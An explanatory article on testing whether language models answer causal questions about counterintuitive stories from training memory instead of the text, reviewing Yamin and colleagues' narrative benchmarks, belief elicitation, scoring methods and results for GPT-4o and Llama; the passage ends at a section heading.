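# When language models answer from memory instead of the story: testing and correcting reliance on known causal relations

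## What it means for a model to ignore a story

A large language model learns from a very large body of text how to continue text and answer questions. When a user asks about a passage, the model can draw on the passage and on what it learned in training. Usually the two agree, and nobody can tell which one produced the answer. When the passage describes something unusual, the two differ, and the model may give an answer that fits the world at large but is wrong for the passage. Researchers have studied this with short stories in which one event causes another that it would not normally cause.

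Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2024), a group at Carnegie Mellon University, use one such story in *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives*. A woman has a stressful job, and its constant demands leave her chronically short of sleep. Surprisingly, the lack of sleep heightens her euphoria and makes her unusually cheerful at work. The cheerfulness then seems to improve her cognitive function. With arrows from cause to effect, the story looks like this:

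stressful job → lack of sleep → increased happiness → improved cognitive function

Suppose someone now asks whether the stressful job led to increased happiness. The story's first sentence links the job to lost sleep, and the next links lost sleep to happiness. The model's instructions allow for indirect causes, so the correct answer is yes. Without the story, a model would be expected to answer no, because stressful jobs tend to make people less happy. That answer is reasonable for jobs in general but wrong for this woman. Yamin and colleagues found that GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, made far more errors on stories like this one than on stories that matched common belief.

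In the story, happiness only "seemed to" help her think, so someone who denies this last link can cite that wording. The question about the job and happiness is the better test because it does not depend on that link.

### Terms and notation

Parametric knowledge, or memory for short, is what a model learned in training and can state without a supplied text. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, defines it as the knowledge encoded in the model's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Context is the text that the user supplies along with the question. A narrative is a context that describes events and, explicitly or implicitly, which caused which. A causal graph is a diagram of those events joined by arrows from cause to effect. A graph that runs in a single line, like the one above,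 is a causal chain. When Yamin and colleagues had a model write their stories, they defined an arrow to mean that the effect would not have happened without the cause.

The notation here follows *That's Deprecated!* (Bae, Churchwell and colleagues, 2025), a paper on models that write computer code. A prompt consists of a context c and a query q. For a model M, M(q) is the answer to the query alone, and M(c, q) is the answer when the context comes before the query. In the example, c is the story and q asks whether the stressful job led to increased happiness. M(q) is presumably "no", and M(c, q) should be "yes".

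A knowledge conflict occurs when the context supports one answer and M(q) is another. Bae and colleagues caution that neither answer is correct merely because of where it came from. The labels identify only the source of each answer, so whoever runs the test has to decide separately which source the model should follow.

Here, a model ignores the story when the story supports an answer other than M(q), but M(c, q) still equals M(q) because the model answered from memory. That cause is hard to establish. On a yes/no question, a model that read the story carelessly, or one that habitually answers "no", would produce the same output. A match with M(q) is therefore a reason to suspect that the model answered from memory, but it doesn't prove it.

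Chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. Here it would go from the job to the lost sleep, then to the cheerfulness, and then to the answer "yes". Context faithfulness is the degree to which a model's answers follow from the supplied text, whether or not that text is true. A model that accurately reports the content of a false document is faithful to it.

### What counts as a correct reading

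A model should answer from the story when the story settles the point, and use outside knowledge for anything the story leaves out.

Readers need outside knowledge to follow the story about the job. They have to know that euphoria and cheerfulness at work amount to increased happiness, or they will miss a link in the middle of the causal chain. In another story by Yamin and colleagues, heavy rain causes both a power outage and flooded streets. The outage disables the traffic lights, the water blocks the roads, and the two together cause a traffic jam. Readers can follow this even though the story does not explain why dark traffic lights hold up cars.

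*Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) also allows that reasoning about a passage may indirectly involve parametric knowledge, even when a model should answer from the passage only. A model that shut out everything it had learned would therefore read worse. To read the job story correctly, the model has to set aside only its belief that sleeplessness makes people miserable, for as long as the question is about this woman, and keep the rest of what it has learned.

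Yamin and colleagues checked whether such odd stories have a single correct reading. Some of the paper's authors, who had not seen the underlying graphs, tried to reconstruct the order of causes from the text of 100 randomly chosen stories. They recovered the unique correct order 98 percent of the time. Outside readers would have made the check more independent, but the result suggests that the stories are clear enough to judge whether an answer is wrong.

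### Misreading a story and doubting a document

A model should sometimes prefer its memory to the text. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, collected Reddit posts containing factual mistakes and wrote questions that the posts answered wrongly. A user who asks such a question wants the fact, so a model that repeats the post has failed them. They want models to have "situated faithfulness", meaning that the model answers correctly whether or not the document is right. They score it by averaging the model's accuracy with correct documents and its accuracy with incorrect ones. Accuracy with incorrect documents cannot exceed accuracy with no document, since a wrong document does not help with a question the model could not already answer.

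A model that sticks to a correct M(q) against a mistaken post earns credit on that measure, but the same behaviour is an error on the job story, because there the person is asking about the text rather than the world. Even someone asking about the world is sometimes better served by the text. Bae and colleagues describe a programming library whose function changed after the model's training ended, so the prompt is up to date and the model's memory is not. Augenstein thinks the general question of when context should override memory is under-explored.

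The question is easier for an invented story, because the story cannot be wrong about a real woman. But a causal question such as "Does a stressful job lead to happiness?" can be about stressful jobs in general or about the job in the story. One woman who grew cheerful on too little sleep does not refute the general rule, so a model can answer "yes" about her without giving up any belief. A model that answers "no" may have read the question as being about jobs in general.

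The question therefore has to name the text. In Yamin and colleagues' experiments on causal links collected from the web, it begins "According to the hypothetical narrative". In their fully synthetic experiments, which include the job story, the prompt only tells the model to use the narrative as context and then asks "Did A cause B?" The past tense suggests that the question is about the story, but a wrong answer could more easily be explained as an answer about the world in general.

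*Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models* (2023) uses stronger cues. It either adds "based on the given text" to the question, or attributes the passage to a narrator named Bob and asks for the answer in Bob's opinion. Wording still strongly affects newer models. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) found that five of them almost always followed a sentence that contradicted what they had learned in training when told to use only the document, and followed it far less often when told to use their own knowledge.

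### Where the question came from

The standard way of testing for this comes from work on question answering, in which a model reads a passage and extracts or writes an answer. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, took questions whose answer was a name, date, number or place, and replaced that answer throughout the passage. In their leading example, the question is whom the United States fought in the First World War. When they replaced "Germany" with "Taiwan" in a passage about the country declaring war on Germany in 1917, the model still answered "Germany".

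The technique is known as entity substitution. Longpre and colleagues applied it only to questions that the model had answered correctly from the unaltered passage, to rule out failures caused by an inability to answer the original question. They computed a memorization ratio, p_o / (p_o + p_s), where p_o is the share of answers that repeat the original and p_s is the share that give the substitute. The ratio excludes answers that are neither, and there were many. For example, when a passage stated that "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile", the model translated the name as "the oiled bird". The models were small by present standards, and the researchers had trained them specially for question answering. One model gave the original answer in up to 20 percent of cases, and another, with different training data, did so in up to 75 percent.

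The survey *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* (2024) reports that entity substitution had become the most popular way to test models on conflicting knowledge. Because the method changes one name and leaves the rest of the passage as it was, the result can be absurd. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) cites a case in which "Heartbreak Hotel" became the answer to a question about whom the Lions played on Thanksgiving. Longpre and colleagues also ran a deliberately nonsensical version, with the United Nations in place of Saint Peter at the gates of heaven, and granted that a model may have good reason to doubt such a passage. Some apparent failures to follow swapped passages may therefore be reasonable responses to implausible text.

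In *Causal Parrots*, Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) make a broader charge, that language models recite causal statements without reasoning causally. They start from the mathematical result that observations cannot settle what causes what without added causal assumptions. Language models learn from text and run no experiments, yet they often answer causal questions correctly. Zečević and colleagues explain this by arguing that the text already contains the conclusions. A person can learn that altitude lowers temperature by measuring both in many places or by reading it in an encyclopedia, but a model can only read it. They conjecture that whenever a model gives a right causal answer, it does so because the causal fact appeared in its training data and repeating it was the best way to reduce training error.

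If models only recited causal facts from their training data, they should fail whenever a story contradicts that data. This conjecture is hard to test directly because, as Zečević and colleagues acknowledge, tracing the relevant facts in the training data is arguably infeasible. Their own small experiment is evidence against its strongest form. They gave models short causal chains, some about melting poles and rising seas, some with an implausible link such as people walking faster, and some with invented words like "Quab" and "Blaong". GPT-4 answered 13 of 15 questions correctly, including all six about purely invented things, for which it had no causal facts to recite. Both mistakes were on chains that involved real concepts. After seeing a few worked examples, it answered all 15 correctly. Zečević and colleagues attribute this to the model keeping strictly to the information provided,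 though they also warn that a model may simply copy the pattern of the examples.

Two mistakes are very few, but they occur where one would expect if memory were interfering with an ability the model otherwise has. *RAudit* (2026) describes significant debate over whether models understand causation, while *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) argues that the comparison to parrots no longer fits models that reason at length before answering. Testers don't need to settle this debate, because a model may be quite able to follow a chain of causes and still not do so when it can answer from memory.

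### Why a causal story is harder than a swapped fact

A model can answer the question about the Taiwan passage by copying the right word from one sentence. The job story doesn't state the answer to its test question anywhere, so the model has to find two links in different sentences and join them by matching the effect in one to the cause in the other, and longer chains require more of these joins.

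Memory also gets more chances to interfere. The swapped passage sets one fact against one belief. A chain of n events contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs in which the earlier event causes the later one, directly or indirectly, and the model may have a view on each. The job story has six:

| Cause and effect | Answer from the story | Likely answer from memory |
|---|---|---|
| stressful job, lack of sleep | yes, stated | yes |
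| lack of sleep, increased happiness | yes, stated | no |
| increased happiness, improved cognitive function | yes, but hedged | yes |
| stressful job, increased happiness | yes, by inference | no |
| lack of sleep, improved cognitive function | yes, by inference through the hedged link | no |
| stressful job, improved cognitive function | yes, by inference through the hedged link | no |

Yamin and colleagues built the story around two of these conflicts, one about the job and happiness and the other about lack of sleep and cognitive function. The other entries in the last column are common-sense guesses. To check them for a particular model, one would have to ask it.

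The table also shows that a model can wrongly answer "no" about the job and happiness in more than one way. It may ignore the chain and answer from its general knowledge of stressful jobs. Or it may follow the chain as far as the lost sleep, then replace the story's claim that lost sleep led to happiness with a premise from memory that it didn't. From that premise, it validly infers that the job didn't lead to happiness either.

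## Building a story that contradicts what the model believes

A story that contradicts one model's beliefs may agree with another's, so a tester has to find out what the particular model believes by asking it the question without the story. This step is called elicitation. A test question is a conflict item if the story and the elicited belief give different answers, and an agreement item if they give the same answer. A test needs both kinds, because a low score on conflict items is little evidence that the model is relying on memory if it scores just as low on agreement items.

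The tester has to identify a belief the model holds and then write a story that contradicts that belief. Mistakes in either step produce misleading scores. If the model never held the belief, a correct answer doesn't show that it set the belief aside. If the story is vague or incoherent, a wrong answer may reflect a reasonable reading of it.

### Asking the model what it believes

Bae and colleagues build the contradiction from the model's own answer. They have a model solve a programming task, note which functions its code uses, and then tell it that one of those functions is deprecated, meaning that programmers should stop using it. The contradiction is therefore specific to each model, because it concerns a function that the model has just used.

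Yamin and colleagues needed whole chains of causes, so they first collected chains from CauseNet, a large collection of causal claims that Heindorf and colleagues published in 2020, and sorted them afterwards. Each CauseNet entry names a cause and an effect and includes sentences from Wikipedia or a web crawl that assert the link. Entries that share an event join into chains such as fatigue → accidents → injury. Yamin and colleagues count every earlier event in a chain as a cause of every later one, so the correct answer under the story for such a pair is always "yes".

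In the first version of their paper, Yamin and colleagues asked the model only whether the first event in each pair typically has a causal effect on the second. They counted the pair as a conflict if the model answered "no," which it did for about 39 percent of the pairs. Their example is a chain that leads from streambank erosion to higher prices.

That is a lot of disagreement with claims that people actually made, and the question itself may explain much of it. A model can answer "no" because it believes that the cause has the opposite effect. It can also answer "no" because it has not encountered the link, the effect is real but rare, it takes the question to be about direct effects only, or it tends to answer "no" to everything. People generally don't connect streambank erosion with prices, and few believe that it lowers them, so a story that connects the two adds a link without contradicting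 much.

The published version of the paper uses a stricter test. Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Struggle to Balance Reasoning and World Knowledge in Causal Narrative Understanding*, ask whether the first event typically has a direct or indirect effect on the second, and then whether such an effect would be atypical. Only the combination "no" and "yes" counts as a conflict. There are four possible combinations:

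| Typically has an effect? | Atypical if it did? | What the answers suggest |
|---|---|---|
| no | yes | The model finds the link unusual: a conflict |
| no | no | The model doesn't expect the link but wouldn't find it strange, or it habitually says "no" |
| yes | no | The model expects the link |
| yes | yes | The answers contradict each other, perhaps because the model habitually says "yes" |

The single question counted both rows that begin with "no" as conflicts. The stricter test drops pairs for which the model answered "no" twice, so it excludes weak expectations and a habit of answering "no". Because it mentions indirect effects, it also excludes pairs that the model had rejected only because the cause was remote. Under this test, about 5 percent of the relations in CauseNet counted as conflicts. The earlier percentage is a share of the pairs in the chains tested, while this one is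 a share of CauseNet's relations. They aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is too wide to treat the two definitions as interchangeable.

Because conflicts were so rare, Yamin and colleagues had to keep sampling until they had 100 narratives with a conflict and 100 consistent with the model's beliefs. They state the rule for a conflict but not for agreement. A tester who repeats the procedure should require "yes" and "no" for an agreement item and discard the mixed cases. Otherwise the agreement group will include pairs on which the model has no clear belief.

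The stricter definition changed the main result little. On CauseNet chains that GPT-4o had put into words, its accuracy on conflict items was 65 percent in the first version and 67 percent in the later one. This is surprising because, if the errors come from memory, removing the weakly held beliefs should have lowered the score. However, the comparison is loose because other parts of the experiment also changed between versions.

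Even the pair of questions doesn't distinguish disbelief from unfamiliarity. "Atypical" applies both to a stressful job that makes someone happy and to an eroding streambank that raises prices, and in the later version Yamin and colleagues still use the streambank as their example of a conflict. Also asking whether the first event tends to prevent or reduce the second would distinguish the two cases.

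The elicitation question also can't be the same as the test question. Without the story, "Did the stressful job lead to increased happiness?" has no answer because it refers to no particular job, so the tester has to ask what typically happens instead. Some models will answer differently depending on how the tester phrases that question. Asking it in several ways, and keeping only the pairs for which the answer stays the same, reduces the risk of mistaking a reaction to the wording for a belief.

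### Measuring how firmly the model holds a belief

A model may give different answers to the same question, so Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side Is Not Enough*, asked their questions repeatedly. They started with 150 multiple-choice questions on psychology, economics and health from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of advanced subject knowledge. A language model judged 142 of them suitable, meaning that at least one wrong answer could support a believable false document. Luo and colleagues then kept the 86 questions that each of the five models in the study answered correctly at least 80 percent of the time.

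All five models had to pass on each item, so they faced the same questions and their scores are comparable. This requirement also makes the items lean towards well-known facts. A tester interested in one model can select items for that model alone and will keep more of them.

An 80 percent threshold is easier to reach by chance on a yes/no question than on one with many options. A model that has no settled view and says "yes" or "no" with equal probability would give a particular one of those answers at least 80 percent of the time in 19 percent of cases with five repetitions, in 5 percent with ten, and in under 1 percent with twenty. Five repetitions are therefore too few. Repetition also doesn't detect a model that says "no" regardless of the question, which will pass easily. Yamin and colleagues' second question detects this bias because a model has to answer "yes" to it to indicate disbelief.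 A careful test would use both repetition and the second question.

A threshold still treats a belief that barely passes the same as one the model never departs from. The simplest measure that keeps the difference is the share of repetitions on which the model gives the same answer. If the software makes it available, the tester can instead use the probability that the model assigns to "no" as its next word. The tester can then check whether accuracy on the story falls as the belief gets firmer, which would be evidence that memory is causing the errors. If accuracy is equally low for weak and strong beliefs, something else about the stories is more likely the cause.

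Some evidence suggests that models are more likely to answer from memory when they hold a belief firmly. Bae and colleagues gave small Llama 3 models prompts that contradicted what they had learned about the capitals of countries and the winners of Olympic gold medals. The models mostly answered from memory about capitals but mostly followed the prompt about medals, presumably because capitals appear far more often in training data. But the researchers only compared these two sets of questions and didn't measure how firmly a model held each belief.

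The text also varies in plausibility. Luo and colleagues had models rate how plausible each false document was. The models being tested almost always pointed out the conflict when the document was very implausible, but only about a quarter of the time when it was very plausible. Two conflict items can therefore differ a good deal in difficulty even if the model holds both beliefs equally firmly, so a tester should record the story's plausibility as well as the strength of the belief.

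### Turning pairs of events into a chain

CauseNet supplies chains ready-made. For their fully synthetic stories, Yamin and colleagues built the chains themselves, using pairs that they call anti-causal. In such a pair, the first event normally brings about the opposite of the second. Cancer and a longer life are an example from their prompt. The procedure has four steps:

1. Ask a language model for an anti-causal pair, and repeat until there are enough pairs.
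2. Number the events so that 1 and 2 form a pair, 3 and 4 form a pair, and so on.
3. Put the odd-numbered events in the first half of the chain and the even-numbered events in the second half.
4. Have a language model write one sentence for each arrow.

With six events, the chain is 1→3→5→2→4→6. The story about the stressful job uses two pairs: stressful job with increased happiness, and lack of sleep with improved cognitive function. Disease and longer life, another of Yamin and colleagues' examples, can serve as a third. The chain then reads:

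stressful job → lack of sleep → disease → increased happiness → improved cognitive function → longer life

The story has to present each event as the cause of the next. So in the story, the stressful job increases happiness, the lack of sleep improves cognitive function, and the disease lengthens life. Someone who relied on general knowledge would deny all three claims.

The interleaving separates the members of each pair by n/2 arrows in a chain of n events, so here the model has to follow three arrows to get from the job to happiness. But a longer story also requires a longer inference, so if accuracy falls as the stories get longer, the cause could be the amount of text, the number of inference steps, or greater reliance on memory.

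In step 4, the model is prompted to write a single sentence that names both events, with the cause before the effect. Yamin and colleagues used this forward order in all their conflict stories, so that an unusual order couldn't cause the errors. In the first version of their paper, they had the model write the whole story at once and told it to keep the causal relations even when they made no sense. Writing one sentence per arrow makes it easier to check that no link is missing.

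They also changed how they obtain the events. The first version asked for a single list in which each event was the opposite of what the previous one would normally cause. The prompt's example was rain, plants dying and increased oxygen. Rain normally keeps plants alive, and dying plants normally mean less oxygen, so both neighbouring pairs are reversed. But the two reversals cancel out, because rain does help plants produce oxygen. After interleaving, the chain is rain → increased oxygen → plants die, and the model already believes the first link. The later version avoids this by generating each pair separately.

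Both versions ask for anti-causal events instead of eliciting the model's beliefs, so neither requires checking that the model rejects the link in each pair. Most models probably would reject the links in the example pairs, which are blatant, but a language model asked for hundreds of pairs may produce some doubtful ones. If one model supplies the events and another takes the test, their beliefs may also differ. Asking the tested model the elicitation questions about each pair would settle this with little extra work.

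### How many of the pairs really conflict

The six-event chain contains 15 pairs in which the earlier event causes the later one. The procedure was designed to produce a conflict on only three of them.

| Pairs in the six-event chain | Number | Likely answer from memory |
|---|---|---|
| The two members of an anti-causal pair | 3 | no, by design |
| Other pairs with one event in each half | 6 | not planned; here probably "no" |
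| Pairs with both events in the same half | 6 | not planned; here probably "yes" |

In this example the first half happens to be misfortunes and the second half benefits, so the six unplanned pairs with one event from each half are probably conflicts too. That won't hold in general. If one pair is about diet and another about traffic, the model may have learned nothing about whether an event from one causes an event from the other.

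A chain of n events has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, of which n/2 are designed conflicts, or one in every n − 1. The four-event job story has two designed conflicts among its six pairs. The longest stories that Yamin and colleagues used had 20 events, so 10 of the 190 pairs in each were designed conflicts.

The choice of which pairs to test therefore matters a great deal. Yamin and colleagues write that they drew ten tuples of events at random from each causal graph, but they don't say that they restricted the draw to the designed pairs. If they drew from all the pairs in a 20-event story, a set of ten questions would include a designed conflict only about half the time, and for most of the supposed conflict questions, nobody would have established what the model believed.

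Yamin and colleagues report that accuracy on these stories tended to fall as the stories got longer. If the questions covered all the pairs and the model failed only on the designed conflicts, accuracy should have risen, because those conflicts would make up a smaller share of the questions in longer stories. So either the questions were mainly about the designed pairs, or many of the errors occurred on pairs that nobody had planned as conflicts. The code that accompanies the paper should show which, and is worth checking before relying on the synthetic results.

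Interleaving can also make the agreement stories strange. Yamin and colleagues build these stories from pairs in which the first event normally does cause the second, such as the two in their prompt, cancer and death, and obesity and bad heart health. Interleaved, these become cancer → obesity → death → bad heart health, so in the story, death would have to lead to heart trouble. Such a story agrees with memory only on the designed pairs. This helps the comparison, because strangeness alone can't explain why models do better on agreement stories if those stories are strange too. But a random question about an agreement story may turn out to be a conflict item.

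In both cases, the remedy is to elicit the model's beliefs about every pair that appears in a question and sort the items by those beliefs, regardless of what the procedure was meant to produce.

### Three kinds of text

The stories that Yamin and colleagues used come in three kinds, which differ in how much of the material a model invented.

A language model supplied both the events and the wording of the roughly 2,500 fully synthetic stories, including the one about the stressful job. These stories give the tester the most control, and their causal claims are explicit. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?*, Saklad, Chadha and colleagues argue more generally that short passages with a few explicitly stated causes don't reflect the complexity of real-world reasoning. Such simple text can still expose a problem in a model, but a model that handles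 it may fail on a long report that leaves its causes implicit.

A model that writes the text may also soften a claim, as it did with the last link of the job story. Luo and colleagues didn't tell the model that wrote their documents which answer was correct. That helps, but a capable model may well know anyway, so someone still has to read the stories and look for hedges.

The semi-synthetic stories take their events from CauseNet, and GPT-4o supplied the wording. For the chain fatigue → accidents → injury, it wrote that fatigue slows reactions and leads to more accidents on the road, and that these often cause serious injury. Here every link is a claim that somebody made on a real web page, so conflicts arise mainly when several ordinary links add up to something unusual. Another of the chains shows how this can go wrong:

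higher prices → reduced demand → lower prices

Each step is ordinary economics. Yamin and colleagues' rule that an earlier event causes every later one then implies that higher prices cause lower prices. A model that answers "no" may be relying on memory, or it may be reasonably rejecting the inference from the two steps, since causal claims about what tends to happen don't always carry over from one end of a chain to the other.

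These conflicts should also be more common between events that are far apart in the chain, where the question is harder anyway. To separate the effect of conflict from that of distance, a tester can compare conflict items with agreement items that span the same number of arrows. Many of the sentences use "can" or "often" and so describe the world in general, which makes it even more important here for the question to refer explicitly to the text.

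The third kind, which Yamin and colleagues call real-world narratives, joins sentences from CauseNet's web sources. Sentences picked at random didn't always make sense together, so the researchers asked a language model whether each sentence followed logically from its neighbour and whether the two expressed the chain. They used only combinations in which every pair passed both checks. For fatigue, accidents and injury, the result is a sentence about long hours in mines and factories followed by one about the leading cause of injury in "this country".

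The sentences in these texts weren't generated by a model for the purpose, but they often don't tell a single story. One text is meant to express the chain bankruptcy → bad credit → rejection → anger. Its first sentence is about a serial bully whose anger results from rejection. The second says that bad credit normally leads to rejection and advertises a loan, and the last says that a lender may turn down an applicant whose bad credit came from a bankruptcy. The bully's rejection is unrelated to the lender's. A careful reader could therefore deny that the text shows bankruptcy causing anger, but the scoring would count that answer as a mistake.

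This may partly explain why GPT-4o did worse on web sentences than on its own wording even when memory and text agreed. The fully synthetic stories are best for detecting an effect of memory, and the web sentences show whether something similar happens in messier text. A low score on the web sentences alone would be weak evidence of that effect.

### Checking the stories with human readers

For the first version of the paper, some of its authors checked the stories. For the later version, three outside graduate students read 150 stories of each kind, with two of them reading every story. They received a list of the events, drew the chain they thought the text implied, and judged whether the text was fluent.

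| Kind of text | Both readers drew the correct chain | Both readers found the text fluent |
|---|---|---|
| Fully synthetic | 98.0% | 96.0% |
| Semi-synthetic | 97.3% | 94.0% |
| Real-world sentences | 97.3% | 92.0% |

Pure guessing can't explain these figures, since even four events can form 24 different chains.

But the readers had an easier task than the models. Every conflict story tells its events in forward order, so a reader could draw the correct chain by listing the events in the order they were mentioned, without thinking about causes. The readers also knew that the events formed a chain. Someone who has to arrange bankruptcy, bad credit, rejection and anger in a line will probably get the order right even after noticing that the sentences are about different people.

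The readers also didn't answer the questions that the models faced. Someone who draws an arrow from the job to lack of sleep, and another from lack of sleep to happiness, isn't quite committed to saying that the job caused the happiness. The check shows that people can tell which order of events the writer intended, but not how many of them would answer "yes" on a conflict item. A better check would be to ask the same yes/no questions of people who haven't seen the graphs, and drop the items on which they disagree. This would also give a human score to compare with the models', which matters most for chains like the one about prices.

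### Ready-made items from CLadder

Instead of writing their own stories, testers can use questions that go against common sense from CLadder, a benchmark that Jin and colleagues published in 2023. Shrestha, Malberg and Groh use it in *From Causal Parrots to Causal Prophets?* to compare models on commonsensical, anti-commonsensical and nonsensical causal structures. The nonsensical items have a similar purpose to the invented words used by Zečević and colleagues.

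The questions cover three levels of causal reasoning: which things tend to occur together, what would happen if someone intervened, and what would have happened if things had been different. This range is wider than that of Yamin and colleagues, who ask whether one event caused another. However, the labels describe what people consider common sense, so a tester who wants to know what a particular model believes still has to query that model.

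Yamin and colleagues also point out that CLadder's questions require the model to calculate with probabilities, so a wrong answer may be an arithmetic error. If the calculations are equally hard, a gap between scores on commonsensical and anti-commonsensical items is therefore more informative than a low score on the anti-commonsensical items. CLadder also tests reasoning from causal graphs, so it is a weaker test of whether a model can work out the causes from an everyday story.

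Researchers still use the items. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) reports that language models' yes/no answers to the anti-commonsense questions reverted to common sense and were right only about half the time. Other researchers give the model less of a story. *LLMs Struggle to Perform Counterfactual Reasoning with Parametric Knowledge* (2025), by Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, changes a single premise and leaves the model to supply the rest from memory.

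## Asking the causal question and scoring the answers

Once the tester has sorted the items into conflict and agreement, the way of asking about them still affects the score a great deal. GPT-4o denied many unusual links when Yamin and colleagues asked about them directly, yet it usually put the same events in the right order when they asked for the whole causal graph. They compared five methods:

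| Method | What the model receives | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | the story and a yes/no question | the model's "yes" or "no" |
| Chain of thought | the same, with an instruction to reason step by step first | the "yes" or "no" after the reasoning |
| Worked examples | the direct question, plus four short stories with a question and answer each | the model's "yes" or "no" |
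| Graph extraction | the story and a request for its causal graph | a program that reads the graph |
| Graph plus story | the story, the graph that the model extracted from it, and a yes/no question | the model's "yes" or "no" |

The direct prompt for the CauseNet stories asks whether, say, fatigue has "a (direct or indirect) causal effect on" injury according to the hypothetical narrative, and ends with "Answer in Yes/No." The words in brackets keep a model from answering "no" merely because fatigue leads to injury through accidents.

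The worked examples are of limited help with the conflict items, which require the model to accept an unfamiliar causal link. One example describes an ordinary chain from rain to plants to oxygen, and another tells a similar chain backwards. Another describes a heatwave unrelated to the factories mentioned beside it. In the remaining example, rain makes plants grow and the plants reduce oxygen, so the answer to whether rain causes more oxygen is "no". This shows the text overriding common knowledge, but only by denying a familiar link. In the first version of the paper, Yamin and colleagues asked whether rain causes less oxygen, with the answer "yes", which is closer to what the test requires. GPT-4o did poorly on conflict stories with either set of examples.

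For graph extraction on the CauseNet stories, the prompt lists the events in random order, with an instruction to arrange them all in a single chain. It doesn't include the yes/no question. If the model writes fatigue → accidents → injury, the program counts fatigue as a cause of injury because it comes earlier. In the graph-plus-story method, the prompt includes the order the model extracted and states that each item causes every item after it. If the extracted order is correct, the model has enough information to answer correctly without using the story.

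### Models and sample sizes

Yamin and colleagues ran all five methods on the fully synthetic stories, using GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the small open model Llama 3.1 8B. The stories had 4, 8, 12, 16 or 20 events. They drew ten pairs of events from each graph and combined the results of five runs with different random seeds.

On the CauseNet stories, they tested only GPT-4o and Llama, using only the direct question, chain of thought and graph extraction. The 200 stories have three to nine events each, and half have a conflict, meaning at least one conflicting pair. They scored pairs rather than stories, so the number of conflict items depends on how many conflicting pairs each story contains. They report the number of stories but not the number of conflict items.

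### Results on the CauseNet stories

| Model and text | Items | Direct | Chain of thought | Graph extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, model-written | agreement | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| GPT-4o, model-written | conflict | 67.2% | 73.1% | 98.7% |
| GPT-4o, web sentences | agreement | 90.9% | 89.2% | 97.9% |
| GPT-4o, web sentences | conflict | 52.1% | 57.6% | 93.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, model-written | agreement | 88.4% | 83.7% | 99.5% |
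| Llama 3.1 8B, model-written | conflict | 61.4% | 57.9% | 98.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, web sentences | agreement | 81.6% | 79.2% | 95.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, web sentences | conflict | 48.8% | 49.9% | 93.2% |

GPT-4o made almost no mistakes on model-written stories that agreed with its beliefs, but got about a third of the conflict items wrong when asked directly. Chain of thought helped GPT-4o a little on conflict items, but it made Llama slightly worse on the model-written stories and hardly changed Llama's score on the web sentences. With graph extraction, both models got more than 93 percent of the items right in every row.

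GPT-4o's score of 52.1 percent on conflict items from web sentences does not indicate guessing. A model that guessed at random would also score about 50 percent on agreement items, where GPT-4o scored 90.9 percent. The correct answer to these questions, according to the story, is "yes", but answering from memory gives "no" on conflict items. A model that always answered from memory would therefore score 0 percent on conflict items and 100 percent on agreement items. GPT-4o's score on conflict items is about halfway between that 0 percent and the 100 percent that perfect reading would give.

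The precision of these figures is uncertain. Yamin and colleagues omit the 95 percent confidence intervals because they are "smaller than 0.3". If that means 0.3 percentage points, it is hard to reconcile with 100 stories. Even if every story had nine events and all 36 pairs were conflicts, there would be only 3,600 conflict items, and the usual margin around 67.2 percent would be about 1.5 points either way. With 200 conflict items, it would be about 6.5 points. An interval as narrow as 0.3 could describe repeated runs on the same items, but it would then leave out the variation between stories. GPT-4o's agreement and conflict scores on direct questions differ by more than 30 points, which is too much for this uncertainty to matter, but its gain of five or six points from chain of thought is less certain.

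### Estimating how often the model answered from memory

The two accuracies can be turned into a rough estimate of how often the model relied on memory. Yamin and colleagues don't make this calculation. Suppose that the model answers from memory on a fraction m of the items, and on the rest reads the story and gets the answer right with probability a. Memory is always right on agreement items and always wrong on conflict items, so:

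- accuracy on agreement items = m + (1 − m)a
- accuracy on conflict items = (1 − m)a

Subtracting the conflict accuracy from the other accuracy gives m. For GPT-4o with direct questions on web sentences, m = 0.909 − 0.521, or about 0.39. For graph extraction on the same text, m = 0.979 − 0.932, or about 0.05. Dividing the conflict accuracy by 1 − m gives a. The table shows m for each case, with a in brackets.

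| Model and text | Direct | Chain of thought | Graph extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, model-written | 0.33 (1.00) | 0.27 (0.99) | 0.01 (1.00) |
| GPT-4o, web sentences | 0.39 (0.85) | 0.32 (0.84) | 0.05 (0.98) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, model-written | 0.27 (0.84) | 0.26 (0.78) | 0.01 (0.99) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, web sentences | 0.33 (0.73) | 0.29 (0.71) | 0.02 (0.95) |

By this estimate, Llama relied on memory somewhat less than GPT-4o on direct questions about model-written stories, but it also read the stories less well. Llama scored lower on the conflict items, so conflict accuracy alone might suggest that it relied more on memory.

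The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- The model reads equally well on both kinds of item. If conflict items are harder for some other reason, such as a greater distance between the events, m comes out too high. If reading accuracy on the web sentences were ten points lower on conflict items, the 0.39 would fall to 0.32.
- The model turns to memory equally often on both kinds of item. It might do so more often when the story looks odd.
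- Whenever the model answers from memory, it gives the answer that it gave during elicitation. If it did so only 90 percent of the time, the gap would understate m, and the 0.39 would rise to nearly 0.5.
- Each answer comes either from memory or from reading. A model that weighs both has no clear m.

For graph extraction, the model gives no yes/no answers, so m is instead roughly the fraction of pairs that the model ordered by what it already believed. The main question in ruling out other explanations is whether the first assumption holds. Until a tester has checked it, m is best treated as the size of the gap that needs explaining.

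### Results on the fully synthetic stories

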